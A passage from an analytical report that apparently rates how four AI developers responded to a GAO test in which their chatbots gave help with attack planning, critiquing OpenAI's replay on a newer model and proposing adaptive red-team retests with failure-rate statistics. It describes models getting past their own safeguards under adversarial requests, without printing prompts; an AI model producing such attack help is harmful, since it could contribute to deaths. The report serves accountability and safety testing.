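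The result also depends on how OpenAI handled the earlier parts of each conversation. If it kept the old model's answers and asked Astra only for the next one, those answers might have encouraged Astra to go along with the user, or made the user's intentions so obvious that refusing was easy. If it let Astra answer from the beginning, some of the user's later messages may no longer have made sense as replies to Astra's answers, and refusing those messages would be weak evidence of better safeguards. Either way, the 325 results are not independent trials, because many of the requests came from the same conversations.

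The new model refused the three worst prompts, which is encouraging but weak statistical evidence. If OpenAI ran each prompt once, three refusals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. OpenAI would also need to rerun the prompts on the old model, which might refuse them too on a second try.

OpenAI could make the replay much stronger by publishing these results without the prompts:

| Result to publish | What it would show |
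|---|---|
| Refusals, safer alternatives and harmful answers for both models, with several runs per request | How large the improvement is, and how much of it could be chance |
| The scoring rule, plus a second count using GAO's rule that information is harmful if it could assist an attack | Whether OpenAI and GAO disagree about the answers or only about how to count them |
| How OpenAI handled the old answers in each conversation | How many of the refusals are informative |
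| Scores from graders who didn't know which model had answered | Whether the graders favored the new model |
| Refusals of harmless questions on the same subjects | Whether Astra is better at recognizing danger or just refuses more |
| The product, settings and account type | Whether the result applies to what ChatGPT users actually get |

All of this would only document the replay. To show that the problem is much rarer, outsiders would have to attack Astra from the beginning and change their approach after each refusal. GAO's investigators are well placed to do this, because they know what worked before and how they scored it. CAISI, the government center that tested ChatGPT Agent, could also do it. Either group should use several testers and give each up to 12 hours on each scenario. If ten testers all failed in a scenario, the true success rate for people of similar skill would probably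 be below 26%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 attempts, all of them failures, or about 700 hours of work. A smaller group could reduce those hours by using automated attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

### Google and the earlier models

Google told GAO that it took the work very seriously. It described its pre-launch requirements and risk controls, and cited a public policy that forbids using its models for dangerous activities. It said it expects users to follow that policy. It also noted that GAO had tested earlier models and said its models had continued to improve.

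The policy shows that the answers GAO obtained were not intended behavior. But it can't stop people who have already decided to break the law, like those GAO's investigators were imitating. Google's pre-launch requirements are more relevant, but here they show only that a model still failed after going through Google's process.

If Google has the transcripts, it could support its claim of improvement by running the same requests on both Gemini 3 Flash and its current models. GAO agreed that it had tested only the versions available at the time, which gives Google a reason to report how its current models respond. GAO's conclusion that the technology can be dangerous "in its current state" also lacks current evidence, since it rests on tests from several months earlier.

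### SpaceXAI and the type of account

SpaceXAI gave the most specific list of changes. It said it had improved its safety training, its moderation of adversarial prompts, and the model's tendency to refuse requests with criminal intent, including hidden intent. It claimed the changes would "significantly raise the barrier" to generating content that could contribute to attack plans.

Each of these changes addresses a plausible cause of the failure, and better training and moderation together could protect users better than a single filter. But a list of improvements does not show how well they work. SpaceXAI could test that by running the same attacks on the old and new versions, then switching off each safeguard in turn to see what it adds.

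SpaceXAI also said that it does not moderate all accounts the same way, and that paid U.S. accounts, like the ones GAO used, pose less risk than free or foreign accounts. If SpaceXAI moderates paid U.S. accounts less strictly, GAO's result may not apply to free users of Grok. A company with limited staff can reasonably watch some accounts more closely than others.

The explanation is much less convincing for this finding. Someone planning an attack in an American city could easily live in the United States and pay for a subscription. SpaceXAI may be right that the average paid account is safer, but a request for help with a bombing is much better evidence of danger than whether the user pays. The company should apply its strictest protections to such requests on every account, and could show that it does by publishing failure rates for paid and free accounts.

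### The ratings

The companies had received GAO's findings by October 16, because a report of that date includes their replies. The 30-day rating was therefore due by November 15, and the 90-day rating is due by January 14, 2027. Tracking would normally wait for the next major release, but all four companies said their products had improved since the test, so the evidence for that claim can be rated now.

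No score is higher than 1, because the published accounts of the replies include no failure rates with a method others could check.

| Developer | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not assessable: said it couldn't verify the results and asked for more detail | 1: accepted publicly that such misuse is possible | 1: said it had added protections | 1: said its product had improved |
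| Google | Not assessable: unclear whether it had the transcripts | 1: replied publicly, without describing the failure | 1: said it continues to improve its safeguards | 1: said newer models are better |
| OpenAI | 1: accepted that three responses fell short of its policies | 1: admitted those failures and described the replay | 1: said that Astra refused the three prompts | 1: reported a replay on Astra, without full results |
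| SpaceXAI | Not assessable: unclear whether it had the transcripts | 1: replied publicly and explained its account rules | 1: listed several improvements | 1: said newer versions are safer |

The three "not assessable" marks depend on what GAO gave each company. OpenAI evidently had the requests from its test, since it replayed them. If Google or SpaceXAI also had theirs and didn't test them, that company's score for reproduction should be 0. A strict rater might also give Anthropic a 0, because it could have written its own requests for the two scenarios while waiting for GAO's details.

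The replies differed despite their identical scores. OpenAI's was the best supported, because the company acknowledged specific failures and tested the old requests on a newer model. A generous rater could give it a 2 for tracking. Anthropic was right to ask for the details it needed, and its objection about uplift would help anyone designing a better test. SpaceXAI said more than Google about what it had changed, but neither provided results.

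Different documents would change each score:

| Developer | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GAO's record of what it shared, followed by Anthropic's own failure counts | A dated notice of the affected Claude versions and the remaining risk | Test results with and without the added protections | A comparison of Claude 4 and a current model on the same requests |
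| Google | GAO's record of what it shared, followed by a test report on Gemini 3 Flash | A dated notice of which products still use the tested model | Failure rates on new variants before and after its safeguard changes | A comparison of Gemini 3 Flash and a current model on the same requests |
| OpenAI | A breakdown of the 325 responses, with the scoring rule | A dated notice of the affected GPT-5 versions and who can still use them | An outsider's report on an adaptive test of Astra | The full replay results for both models, with the method |
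| SpaceXAI | GAO's record of what it shared, followed by a test report on Grok 4 | A dated notice of the risk on each type of account | Failure rates before and after the listed improvements | A comparison of Grok 4 and a current model on the same requests |

Some of these documents may already exist. For example, if a company's full letter to GAO contains failure rates and a method, the relevant score should rise to 2.

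The finding counts as severe because the behavior could contribute to deaths. The proposed minimum after 30 days is a 2 for reproduction, a 1 for disclosure, and a 1 for mitigation with temporary containment in place. OpenAI falls short on reproduction, and the results for the other three developers are undetermined. OpenAI is the only one known to have examined its own transcripts, so the undetermined results don't mean the others responded better. By January 14, all four would need a 2 on each of reproduction, disclosure and mitigation. OpenAI could probably come close to meeting that standard by publishing work it has already done.

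### Follow-up since November

News coverage since the release has added little evidence about the fixes. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the test involved an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, including in its GPT-6 models. The spokesperson also mentioned testing by external experts, but did not say that any of them had repeated GAO's test. The coverage contains no new test results from Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI. A developer may have published a retest on its own website without press coverage, so the developers' websites are the first place to check when updating the ratings.

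OpenAI may already need to repeat its replay, since a Tom's Guide headline refers to a new GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT.

GAO's usual follow-up system won't help here because the report contains no recommendations. Walsh told FedScoop that GAO made none because the report reviews private companies' products rather than a federal agency.

Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. She could ask GAO what it gave each company and ask the companies for their test results. The committee could receive the dangerous details in confidence and publish the failure rates, letting the public check the companies' claims of improvement against evidence for the first time.
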